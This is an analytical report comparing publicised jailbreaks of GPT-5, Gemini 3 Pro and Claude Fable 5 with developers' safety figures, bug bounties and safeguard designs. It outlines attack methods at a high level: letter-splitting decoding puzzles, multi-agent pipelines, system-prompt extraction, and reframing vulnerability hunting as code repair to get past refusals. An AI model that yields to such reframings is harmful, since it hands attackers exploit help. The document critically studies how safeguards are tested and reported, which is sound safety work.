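Business alignment is the clearest example. According to CyberScoop, it covers whether the model refuses tasks outside its domain, leaks data or promotes competing products. A model with no system prompt hasn't been told its domain or which company it works for, so it can hardly refuse off-topic tasks. GPT-4o scored zero in the same configuration, so GPT-5's near-zero score mostly reflects how SPLX set up the test.

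The overall score is also hard to interpret because SPLX does not explain how it combines the categories. It is not a plain average. When SPLX replaced the basic prompt with its hardened one, GPT-5 improved on security and business alignment and stayed at 100 on trustworthiness, yet its overall score fell from 57 to 55. Safety, the only category that got worse, must therefore carry far more weight than security or business alignment. SPLX's post lists as a takeaway that prompt hardening brings GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels", but in its own tests GPT-5 scored slightly lower overall with SPLX's hardening product than with a short generic instruction.

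SPLX does not name the GPT-5 variant it tested. Its test without a system prompt was probably run through the API, where "gpt-5" means the reasoning model, but that is a guess. The post also describes the basic prompt inconsistently, as a minimal, generic safety instruction in one place and as "OpenAI's internal prompt layer" in another.

The safety score is the closest match to OpenAI's jailbreak table, since both concern harmful content. It was 14 out of 100, while both GPT-5 models scored at least 0.934 in OpenAI's table. If SPLX's graders were sound, its attacks were far more effective than the known jailbreaks OpenAI used. SPLX said one of its most effective attacks breaks up the letters of a request and presents it as a decoding puzzle, and reported that similar tricks had worked on several other companies' models. But SPLX published neither its grading rules nor any error rate. SecurityWeek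 quotes the start of an answer in which GPT-5 cheerfully agrees to explain how to build a bomb, but the quotation ends before any explanation. Souly and colleagues had shown how easily a grader can mistake such willingness for real help.

A test by another vendor suggests that scores depend heavily on the choice of attacks. Promptfoo (2025), which offers tools for testing AI models, ran over 1,600 probes on GPT-5 in 39 categories that month, and the overall pass rate appears to be 77.2%. GPT-5 passed every probe from BeaverTails, a published collection of malicious prompts. It passed only 40% of those based on Pliny's jailbreaks and 38% of those about improvised explosive devices, two categories that resemble the attacks that made the news. The percentages are consistent with about 45 probes per category, so each is a rough estimate.

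SPLX's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o could be more damaging to OpenAI than any single score, because both models were tested with the same attacks and graders. According to OpenAI, the fast GPT-5 model was about level with GPT-4o against known jailbreaks, and the reasoning model was better than either. SPLX found GPT-4o ahead overall in every configuration. This is partly believable, because GPT-4o had had more than a year of repairs. OpenAI also reported that gpt-5-main had become worse in a separate test of whether models obey a developer's system prompt over a user's message, including whether they keep the prompt secret, and promised a fix.

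But GPT-4o's security score fell from 82 to 52 when SPLX added a safety instruction, which should have helped. Perhaps some of the attacks only make sense when there is a system prompt to steal or override. If not, the scores are very noisy. Either way, the security scores without a system prompt, 82 for GPT-4o and 2 for GPT-5, are weak evidence that GPT-5 was 40 times less secure.

### OpenAI's reply and the verdict of "nearly unusable"

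When CyberScoop asked about SPLX's results, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had tested GPT-5 with StrongReject. A spokesperson told SC Media that OpenAI was continually improving its safeguards against jailbreaks. Neither reply disputed a particular finding, and citing StrongReject, a test of known jailbreaks, did not answer the criticism. OpenAI's system card had better evidence in Microsoft's million conversations, but citing them would have drawn attention to the multi-turn attacks that got through.

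Ante Gojsalic, SPLX's chief technology officer, told CyberScoop that GPT-5's performance was "terrible" and that the developers had probably run a narrow set of tests with little relevance to industry. He is right about relevance, since a bank that puts a chatbot on its website cares whether it will go off topic or recommend a competitor, and OpenAI's jailbreak table doesn't measure either.

SPLX's results do not show that GPT-5 is "nearly unusable," however. SPLX applied that verdict to the model with no instructions, which is not how a bank would deploy it. A short generic instruction raised the score from 11 to 57. SPLX concludes that large gaps remain even then, and recommends adding its own kind of runtime filter. That advice may be sound, but it would apply to almost any model. SPLX called GPT-4o the most robust model in its tests, though without a system prompt it scored 29 overall,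 20 on safety and zero on business alignment. By then, businesses had been building products on GPT-4o for over a year.

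## Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025: a five-minute break with little published to compare it with

Google released Gemini 3 Pro and its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) on 18 November 2025. On 1 December, news spread in English that Aim Intelligence, a Seoul start-up that tests AI systems for weaknesses, had got past the model's safeguards in five minutes. According to Android Authority's *Google's Gemini 3 jailbroken in minutes, and the fallout is alarming* (2025), the model gave detailed steps for making the smallpox virus and built a website with instructions for homemade explosives and the nerve agent sarin. If those answers were as good as Aim believed, this break was far more serious than the one in which testers got firebomb recipes from GPT-5.

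### Five minutes of work, thirteen days after the release

The five minutes in the headline is how long the attack took, not how soon after launch it happened. Android Authority wrote about it thirteen days after the model's release. None of the English-language coverage dated the test, so Aim may have run it on launch day or more than a week later.

It is also unclear what the five minutes include. Aim Intelligence's researchers attack models professionally. In a press release, the company described a method it had presented at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, for compressing an attack of many messages into a single prompt. A team that already has a technique like that only needs time to adapt it, and the five minutes wouldn't include the time spent developing it. The coverage also didn't give the number of attempts. Somebody typing by hand might make a dozen in five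 minutes, while a script could send hundreds.

Davies had estimated five hours for a biological jailbreak, so five minutes would be remarkable unless Gemini 3 Pro had weaker biological safeguards than other developers' models. That is possible, because Google had concluded that the model was not capable enough in biology to need its strictest treatment.

### What Aim disclosed

The story comes from one article in the *Maeil Business Newspaper*, a South Korean daily. Notebookcheck's *Gemini 3 Pro explains how to make bioweapons and explosives* noted that all the other reporting relied on it, so the several articles are one piece of evidence. Notebookcheck also said that Aim had published no paper, no dataset, and no details of its prompts or the structure of the experiment. Gizbot's *Gemini 3 Pro Raises Safety Questions* added that Aim had not shared any of the conversations, which made the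 severity impossible to judge.

Aim itself judged the smallpox steps "viable", and none of the three outlets mentioned any check by a virologist or chemist. This is a serious gap, because experts tend to be less impressed by such answers than jailbreakers are. OpenAI had judged only three of the 46 biology jailbreaks reported for GPT-5 to be of practical use. Aim had a good reason not to publish instructions for a smallpox virus, but it could have shown them to an outside expert and published the expert's opinion.

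Aim's targets included biology, chemistry and explosives. If one technique had worked on all of them, that would suggest a universal jailbreak, but the news coverage did not establish that one had. Android Authority wrote that the researchers bypassed "all" of the model's ethical guardrails, but a handful of requests is not enough to show that.

The coverage did not identify the jailbroken product either. Google offers Gemini 3 Pro in its consumer app, in developer tools and on its cloud service. Cloud customers can choose how strictly content filters block harmful material, according to Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, and Google describes these filters as a layer independent of the model. A jailbreak in the consumer app would have got past whatever protections Google runs there, while a jailbreak through the cloud with the filters turned down would show much less about the whole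 system.

The researchers also got Gemini to make a slide deck mocking its own security failure, titled "Excused Stupid Gemini 3". The deck is not evidence of a jailbreak, because self-mockery is not among the six kinds of harmful content that Google's card lists.

Android Authority asked Google for comment but printed no reply. Notebookcheck and Gizbot printed none either, so readers could not learn whether Google had reproduced the attack or fixed anything.

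### Google's scores are changes from the previous model

In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google reported only how much each safety score had changed since Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas OpenAI had published absolute scores for GPT-5, such as 0.995, which a critic could try to contradict.

| Automated test | Change from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google's label |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of text answers | −10.4% | none |
| Safety in multiple languages | +0.2% | non-egregious |
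| Safety of answers about images | +3.1% | non-egregious |
| Tone of refusals | +7.9% | none |
| Unjustified refusals | +3.7% | non-egregious |

Google wrote that Gemini 3 Pro did better overall on safety and that a manual review found the losses were mostly false alarms or not egregious. The "non-egregious" label appears only on increases, so an increase on those rows seems to be a loss, and the −10.4% for text seems to mean fewer unsafe answers. For tone, Google said a higher score is better.

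Even with the signs settled, we cannot work out the rate of unsafe answers from the change alone. Google called the scores an "absolute percentage increase or decrease", which most naturally means percentage points. If so, Gemini 2.5 Pro must have given unsafe answers to at least 10.4% of the prompts, since the new model's rate cannot be below zero. But Google might have meant a proportional change, in which case there is no such minimum. The table below shows the new model's rate under each reading for three invented starting rates.

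| Unsafe answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro, if −10.4% means percentage points | Gemini 3 Pro, if −10.4% is proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| 20% | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| 40% | 29.6% | 35.8% |

The published score is therefore equally consistent with refusal rates of 98.4% and 64.2%. Older cards don't help, because Google had changed its tests and warned that the new results were not comparable with earlier ones. The card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, added little. The blog commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* called its everyday safety numbers "a wash" against Gemini 3 Pro's. A reader could conclude that 3.1 Pro was about as safe as 3 Pro, and that 3 Pro was safer than 2.5 Pro on text, but could not tell how safe any of them was.

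These were also automated tests of Google's content policies, and the card does not present them as jailbreak tests. Google gave no figure for jailbreak resistance. It named "jailbreak vulnerability" as one of the model's two main risks, and described it as improved since Gemini 2.5 Pro but still an open research problem. The other main risk was that the model might get worse over many-turn conversations. Google's cloud documentation also warns customers that motivated attackers may still succeed with jailbreaks.

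Aim's claim does not contradict any of this, because Google had conceded that jailbreaks would work. Aim could only have disputed the claim that they worked less well than before, which would have required running the same attacks on both models and comparing the success rates.

In December 2025, 0DIN, which publishes a scoreboard of jailbreak tests, gave Gemini 3 Pro a risk score of 2.6%, with 14 known vulnerabilities, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 51.0%, with 275. This appears to support Google, but much of the gap may come from the older model's longer exposure to attackers. 0DIN also shows ratings for a random sample of attacks on each model, on a scale that runs to 10. Both samples average about 2.5, so the two models look equally vulnerable to the sampled attacks.

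### The capability tests and the smallpox claim

Google's other launch document, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), is closer to what Aim claimed. It describes Google's tests of whether the model could contribute to severe harm. Google sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards might add to the risk of a catastrophe. A model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not crossed it.

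The evidence came from several kinds of test, mostly on a similar earlier version of the model:

- On multiple-choice questions, the model improved on general laboratory biology but showed no statistically significant change on troubleshooting virology experiments.
- Answers to open-ended questions were generally accurate, but they added little to what was already on the web and lacked the detail an inexperienced attacker would need.
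- Experts worked through attack scenarios stage by stage and compared the model's help with what the internet alone provides. They found minimal uplift, mostly in time saved. In biology and chemistry, the answers lacked correct multi-step procedures.
- Outside testers found that the model could save time for technically trained users in biology and chemistry. For less trained users its help was minimal and sometimes worse than nothing.

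Aim claimed that it got past the safeguards and that the model then gave viable instructions for making smallpox. The second claim is about the model's capability. If the instructions would have worked for a novice and went beyond what a search engine finds, Google's experts missed something important.

I think it is more likely that Aim overrated the answer. Its staff specialize in AI security, and a fluent account of published virology can easily look like a working protocol to people outside the field. Still, a single practical answer would be consistent with Google's findings, since Google called the model's information accurate and "occasionally actionable" but found that it generally fell short. Without an expert's reading of Aim's transcripts, nobody outside the firm can settle the question.

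Google's report also shows that the company could publish more useful numbers. In its hacking tests, Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. A persistent jailbreaker can also try many times and needs only one success, but the model card doesn't give the number of attempts behind its safety scores. The report also says that outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and extremism. They must have had an absolute rate of harmful answers, but Google described it only as "low".

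### Gemini 2.5 Pro: three weeks without a card

Google released the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in late March 2025 without a model card or any safety figures. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, listed three sets of public promises that the omission appeared to break. In July 2023, Google had agreed at the White House to publish reports on major new models, including the results of adversarial testing. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

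A spokesperson said Google had tested the model before releasing it and that the documents were "forthcoming". The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, about three weeks after the launch. It was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called its safety information "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report once the final version was available.

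Anyone who jailbroke Gemini 2.5 Pro in those three weeks had no official figure to compare the result with. OpenAI had left a similar gap of twelve weeks with GPT-4o. In November, Google published the Gemini 3 Pro card at the model's launch, but the card still gave no jailbreak rate.

### Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026

Google was more forthcoming about the next generation. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September 2026. Google first gave access, without the usual guardrails, to cyber defenders it had vetted (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). On 13 October it released the model generally and published a post on the model's safeguards, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

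According to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian summary of that post, Google runs three layers of protection against jailbreaks while the model is in use. The first analyses the request and the conversation around it. The second uses components inside the system to look for dangerous inputs that seem harmless. The third monitors the model's reasoning continuously and can cut off a conversation that turns dangerous. Google also said that the model blocks more prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than its predecessors did.

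The one absolute rate in the summary is for prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page, code or an email, hoping that an AI system working for somebody else will obey them. Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon followed such instructions in 0.7% of cases. The figure does not measure jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers jailbreaks in a separate section on adversarial robustness. The section first explains how Google evaluates the severity of jailbreaks and the model's resistance to them, then covers two subjects, cybersecurity and chemical and biological harm. Its scope would include a claim like Aim's about smallpox or sarin, but not a launch-day jailbreak that produced explicit lyrics or a recipe for an illegal drug.

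No news outlet appears to have reported a jailbreak of Gemini 4 Argon in the first days after its general release. This is only weak evidence that the new layers work, because hobbyists often announce their successes on social media without attracting press coverage. The staged release may also have made launch day less eventful. For the first two weeks, the only outsiders with access were professionals whom Google had already exempted from the guardrails, so they had little reason to break them.

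## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: a disputed jailbreak

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Pliny announced a jailbreak the next day. Anthropic replied that Pliny had not shown a jailbreak. The reply was far more specific than OpenAI's comments on GPT-5, so outsiders can compare it with what Anthropic published before the dispute.

### A strong model with a weaker one behind it

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, such as companies that defend important software, mainly because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos 5 without safeguards succeeded in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the best model Anthropic already sold to everyone.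 Fable 5's cyber safeguards are meant to keep that extra ability from the public.

They do this with classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Another classifier covers work on building frontier AI systems. The cyber classifiers operate in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The system uses both verdicts to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained this system largely on long hacking tasks that a model carries out with tools, because it considers these the main route to large-scale abuse.

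In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice naming the model that answered. Developers who use the API get a refusal by default but can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead. An attacker who triggers the classifiers therefore gets, at best, an answer from a weaker model that was already available.

Anthropic tuned the classifiers to block too much. It wrote in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests, and that most biology and chemistry questions would go to Opus 4.8 for now. Outside the listed subjects, the main defence is the model's training to refuse.

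### What Anthropic claimed at launch

The launch post included two strong results on cybersecurity. An external bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find faults, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. An unnamed outside partner had found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about planning attacks, developing exploits or evading defences, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques.

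In the same post, Anthropic said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. Its stated goal was to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

The system card gives the details behind the headline results:

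| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | about 100,000 attempts | two narrow jailbreaks, no universal one |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | no jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final cyber safeguards | a few hours, then about two days | answers to single harmful questions, then partial success on longer tasks |
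| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | five days to adapt one attack, about five on another | a working exploit for one Firefox flaw, no universal jailbreak |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final cyber safeguards | 30 public jailbreak techniques | no harmful single-message answers |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | up to 400 turns per run | 5% of mostly simple tasks completed |

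The 1,000-hour figure comes from the public bounty, whose participants attacked Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. Opus 4.8 was protected by the same classifier as Fable 5 and a probe that Anthropic had retrained for Opus 4.8. Anthropic didn't time the participants but estimated the hours from the number of attempts. The estimate works out at about 36 seconds per attempt, so many attempts were presumably quick variations on earlier ones. The bounty on Fable 5 was much smaller. Anthropic disclosed all this in the system card but not in the sentence of the launch post that news outlets were likely to repeat.

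Bounty participants also lacked some of the tools a real attacker would have. They had no API access, so they could not heavily automate their attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block to try a different continuation. Anthropic listed both limits. Fable 5 became available through the API on launch day.

The unnamed partner got no harmful answers to single questions about hacking, but the UK AI Security Institute had a jailbreak for such questions within a few hours. The results probably differ because the partner ran a static test of techniques that were already public, while the institute developed a new one. The institute then extended its attack to longer tasks, where the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps, but it could not reliably get a complete attack. The institute was still working on this when Fable 5 launched. It warned against using its testing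 time to compare Fable 5's robustness with that of other models, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of task.

The card also gives refusal rates for ordinary harmful requests, which Anthropic calls harmless response rates. The test covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, with one message per conversation. Fable 5 scored 96.94% through the API and 98.51% on the claude.ai website, where Anthropic adds its own standing instructions. Mythos 5, without the safeguards, scored 97.09% through the API. This is within the margin of error of Fable 5's API score, so the new classifiers made no measurable difference on these requests.

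### Pliny's claim and Anthropic's reply

Pliny wrote on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny said they had used several AI agents together to prompt the model and had obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny published several screenshots and what they said was Fable 5's system prompt.

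The system prompt is weak evidence of a jailbreak, because a model can reveal its instructions without helping with anything dangerous, and Anthropic publishes its system prompts anyway.

Anthropic's spokesperson made several points to SecurityWeek:

- Some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 at all.
- The outputs that did come from Fable 5 held only general information that was already public.
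- Coaxing a model past its conversational refusals is a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models, and it does not disable the classifiers, which run separately.
- A wider review of recent use had found no sign that anybody had got past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

The first point is plausible because an answer in a Fable 5 conversation may come from Opus 4.8, and a screenshot can easily omit the notice that identifies the model. Pliny's agents may also have included other companies' models. SecurityWeek did not report which model Anthropic believed had written the answers.

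If the disputed answers came from Opus 4.8, the classifiers worked as designed. Pliny would still have got an Anthropic model to say something it should not have, but a model without the abilities that made Anthropic cautious about releasing Mythos.

The point about the classifiers is sound, since defeating one layer does not defeat the others, but it ignores the subjects of the answers that Fable 5 did write. No classifier on Anthropic's list covers psychological manipulation, so an answer on that subject could not show that a classifier had failed. Anthropic had said, however, that most chemistry questions would go to Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 itself answered Pliny's chemistry questions, the classifiers let through requests of a kind they were meant to catch, even if the answers were harmless. Anthropic could have settled this by listing which model wrote each answer.

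Neither side published enough for an outsider to settle the dispute. The coverage of Pliny's claim doesn't include the number of attempts or an expert assessment of the answers. Anthropic gave SecurityWeek its conclusions without the supporting records. It had those records, because it had announced at launch that it would keep all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. But a search of them can only find jailbreaks that the searchers recognise. If Anthropic's review relied on tools similar to its classifiers, an attack that got past the classifiers could have been missed by the review too.

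Independent testers had little time to repeat Pliny's work. Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from all users until 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anyone who tried Pliny's method after the model returned might have been testing different safeguards.

### Whether "jailbreak" had this meaning before

The spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities, such as developing biological weapons or carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks. Anthropic had used the word more broadly on 9 June.

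A footnote to Anthropic's launch post defined a universal jailbreak as a prompt, script or harness that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. (A harness is the ordinary software around a model that feeds it instructions and tools.) The footnote also mentioned "more minor jailbreaks" that work only in very limited contexts or need extra effort to adapt to each new situation.

The system card is even harder to reconcile with the reply. In it, Anthropic equated jailbreaks with deliberate attempts to circumvent safeguards, including "custom harnesses and multi-agent pipelines", which is close to how Pliny described the attack on Fable 5. Anthropic also counted two successes in the public bounty as jailbreaks, although both were on the simpler tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Those two might not have qualified under the spokesperson's standard.

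Anthropic's earlier and later documents also use the broad meaning. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic used "jailbreak" for techniques that circumvent protections and called only universal ones "most concerning". After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic described jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, and wrote that some unlock only minor undesirable behaviours. It also listed the model's safety training as a layer of protection. By that description, talking the model out of a refusal is a jailbreak, though perhaps a trivial one.

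The demand for meaningful help has better support, since StrongReject also gives no credit for empty answers. But StrongReject does not require uplift, as Anthropic's spokesperson did. Uplift is a sensible way to judge how much a jailbreak matters, but it is a poor test of whether one happened.

Anthropic would have had a stronger position if it had said that Pliny had shown a minor jailbreak of the model's refusals but not of the classifiers. That would have matched its own definitions and conceded little, since it had never promised that Fable 5 would resist every minor jailbreak.

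### The figures that Pliny's claim touches

The strong results in the launch post were about cybersecurity, so the answers Pliny obtained on explosives and psychological manipulation are not relevant to them. The cybersecurity answers could count against the claim that no universal jailbreak had been found, but only if one technique had unlocked most kinds of hacking help. The evidence SecurityWeek describes, a handful of screenshots on four subjects, falls well short of showing that.

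Pliny's reported jailbreak is compatible with the unnamed partner's result of zero, which covered single messages using 30 known techniques. Pliny used several agents and a method of their own. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak, described in Anthropic's system card, had already shown that a new technique could get answers to single hacking questions.

The refusal rates are the closest match to Anthropic's complaint about "conversational refusals". They include the model's own answers, and the model fails on some plain requests even without a jailbreak. The 96.94% rate through the API means about one unsafe answer in every 33 harmful prompts, and the 98.51% rate on the website means about one in 67. Anthropic also ran tests in which a simulated user pushed the conversation towards harm over several turns. In the child safety tests, Fable 5 behaved properly throughout in 88% of conversations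 through the API and 96% on the website.

Given these figures, it is unsurprising that a determined person got something objectionable out of Fable 5. Pliny's claim could be true without contradicting any figure in the card. It casts the most doubt on the launch post's opening description of a model "made safe for general use", which has no figure attached.

### What the critics concluded

Security technologist Bruce Schneier treated the jailbreak as fact. His 23 June post on Schneier on Security, *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), described Fable 5 as the supposedly safe version of Mythos, with guardrails against its use in cyberattacks, and said the restriction "was bypassed within days". The two-sentence post does not mention Anthropic's rebuttal.

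Pliny's evidence does not fully support the verdict. Bypassing the restriction on cyberattacks would mean getting Mythos-level help with one, and Anthropic had said that the genuine Fable 5 answers contained only general information. Schneier gave no reason to disbelieve this. Even if the verdict were correct, a bypass within days would be close to Anthropic's prediction that its safeguards would last several days against top experts.

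Schneier's longer essay, *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026), on Schneier on Security, makes a stronger case, arguing that there is no foolproof way to stop people using AI models for harmful tasks, and that companies keep their safety trade-offs secret and expect the public to trust them. The second complaint fits this dispute well. Anthropic had published an unusually detailed account of its testing before the launch, but it asked the public to take its word on what Pliny had obtained.

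Schneier also argues that the software around a model matters as much as the model itself, and that cheaper models with better harnesses can match much of what Mythos and Fable do. If he is right, both the advantage attackers would gain from a jailbreak of Fable 5 and the protection the public would get from strong safeguards on a single model would be smaller than Anthropic expected.

Another tester, 0DIN, found that 11 jailbreaks from its own catalogue worked against Fable 5 before the suspension, compared with 91 against Opus 4.8.

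### The Constitutional Classifiers challenge of 2025

Anthropic had been through something similar in February 2025, when it announced Constitutional Classifiers, the method on which it later modelled Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The classifiers were meant to stop universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

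Before the announcement, Anthropic had run a bug bounty on a prototype. Its 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over about two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. The full reward of up to $15,000 required one jailbreak that worked on all ten, and nobody found one.

But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version. It put this version on the web for anyone to attack, with eight questions about chemical weapons as successive levels. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part, exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the system and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Someone had beaten it after five days. In the end four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

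The 2025 bounty and public challenge results were both true. They differ partly because the bounty and the challenge tested different versions of the classifiers, but they would not conflict much even if the systems had been identical. The 1,000 hours of testing were likewise done on Opus 4.8, while the public received Fable 5.

### Reading "none found in N hours"

Suppose that attackers find a universal jailbreak once in every H hours of work, on average, and that discoveries come at random. The chance of finding none in N hours is then

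chance of none = e^(−N ÷ H)

where e is about 2.718. The table applies this to Fable 5's 1,000 hours and to the 3,000 hours of the prototype bounty.

| Average effort per universal jailbreak | Chance of none in 1,000 hours | Chance of none in 3,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 330 hours | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 hours | 37% | 5% |
| 3,700 hours | 76% | 44% |
| 10,000 hours | 90% | 74% |

The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. At that rate, the 3,000-hour bounty, which found none, had a 44% chance of that result. A 1,000-hour bounty would find none about three times in four.

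By the usual 5% standard, a thousand hours without a universal jailbreak rules out only systems that would be broken more often than about once in 330 hours of similar effort. A system that took an hour or two to break would almost certainly have been broken during the bounty, but the result can't distinguish a safeguard that lasts 1,000 hours from one that lasts 100,000.

After a public release, attackers can match the hours of testing cited in a launch post within days. The 339 participants of 2025 worked for about 11 hours each and together put in around 740 hours a day, so they would have reached 1,000 hours in less than a day and a half. Fable 5 had far more users on its first day, although most of them had no interest in attacking it.

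The formula treats all hours of effort as equal, but they aren't. The UK AI Security Institute used cybersecurity experts and automated methods to find its first jailbreak of Fable 5's cyber safeguards in a few hours. Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting one attack to the final safeguards. Attackers also learn from each other and reuse earlier work, so later discoveries tend to come faster than the formula implies. But a company that monitors its traffic can patch holes and ban accounts while attackers are still developing an attack, which would make their next hour less productive.

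A statement like this would be more informative if it included who did the work, which version they attacked, what tools they had, and what counted as success. Anthropic published nearly all of this for Fable 5, but mostly in the system card, and the short version in the launch post made the evidence look stronger than it was. With those details, the claim is evidence that Anthropic met its modest goal of making universal jailbreaks slow and costly, at least for attackers limited to the bounty's tools. It gives little reason to expect that nobody will find one, and Anthropic wrote after the suspension that somebody probably would eventually.

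## The Amazon report, the withdrawal of Fable 5 and a scale for rating jailbreaks

On 12 June 2026, two days after Pliny announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department order placing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Foreign nationals could not use either model without a licence. US rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreign residents and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls this the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

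On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

### Which jailbreak prompted the order

Some accounts blamed Pliny's post. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* noted that the government did not publish its order or its reasons, and other theories soon appeared. SiliconANGLE (2026) mentioned the UK AI Security Institute as a possible cause, because Davies had written on X on 9 June that its team had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak. It also cited a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon had found a jailbreak that alarmed the Commerce Department. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models.

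Officials' accounts support the Amazon explanation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak while testing Fable 5, Tom's Hardware reported. That description does not fit Pliny, who posts jailbreaks publicly. Administration officials named Amazon in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' leading models.

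Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, was more guarded when a House committee questioned him in July. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) carries out such assessments.

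Both accounts can be true, since Amazon's warning may have led the government to run its own tests. A US official described roughly that sequence in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). But neither Kessler nor that official gave any test results, and Anthropic wrote on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence. Amazon's report probably started the process, but how much the government's own tests contributed is unknown.

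The two sides also disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call was just a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, with no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. If officials imposed the controls partly because they thought Anthropic was uncooperative, the order is weaker evidence that the jailbreak was severe.

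### What Amazon's researchers did

The best public account of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review it. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. Amazon's researchers gave several Claude models open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to repair it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, working by hand in several steps.

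Kahn (2026) pointed out in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses. Moussouris argued that this was not a bypass, because finding, fixing and testing is what defenders do every day.

Anthropic's description is slightly less favourable to the company, which said that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two descriptions may refer to the same output, because a script that checks a repair often has to attempt the attack.

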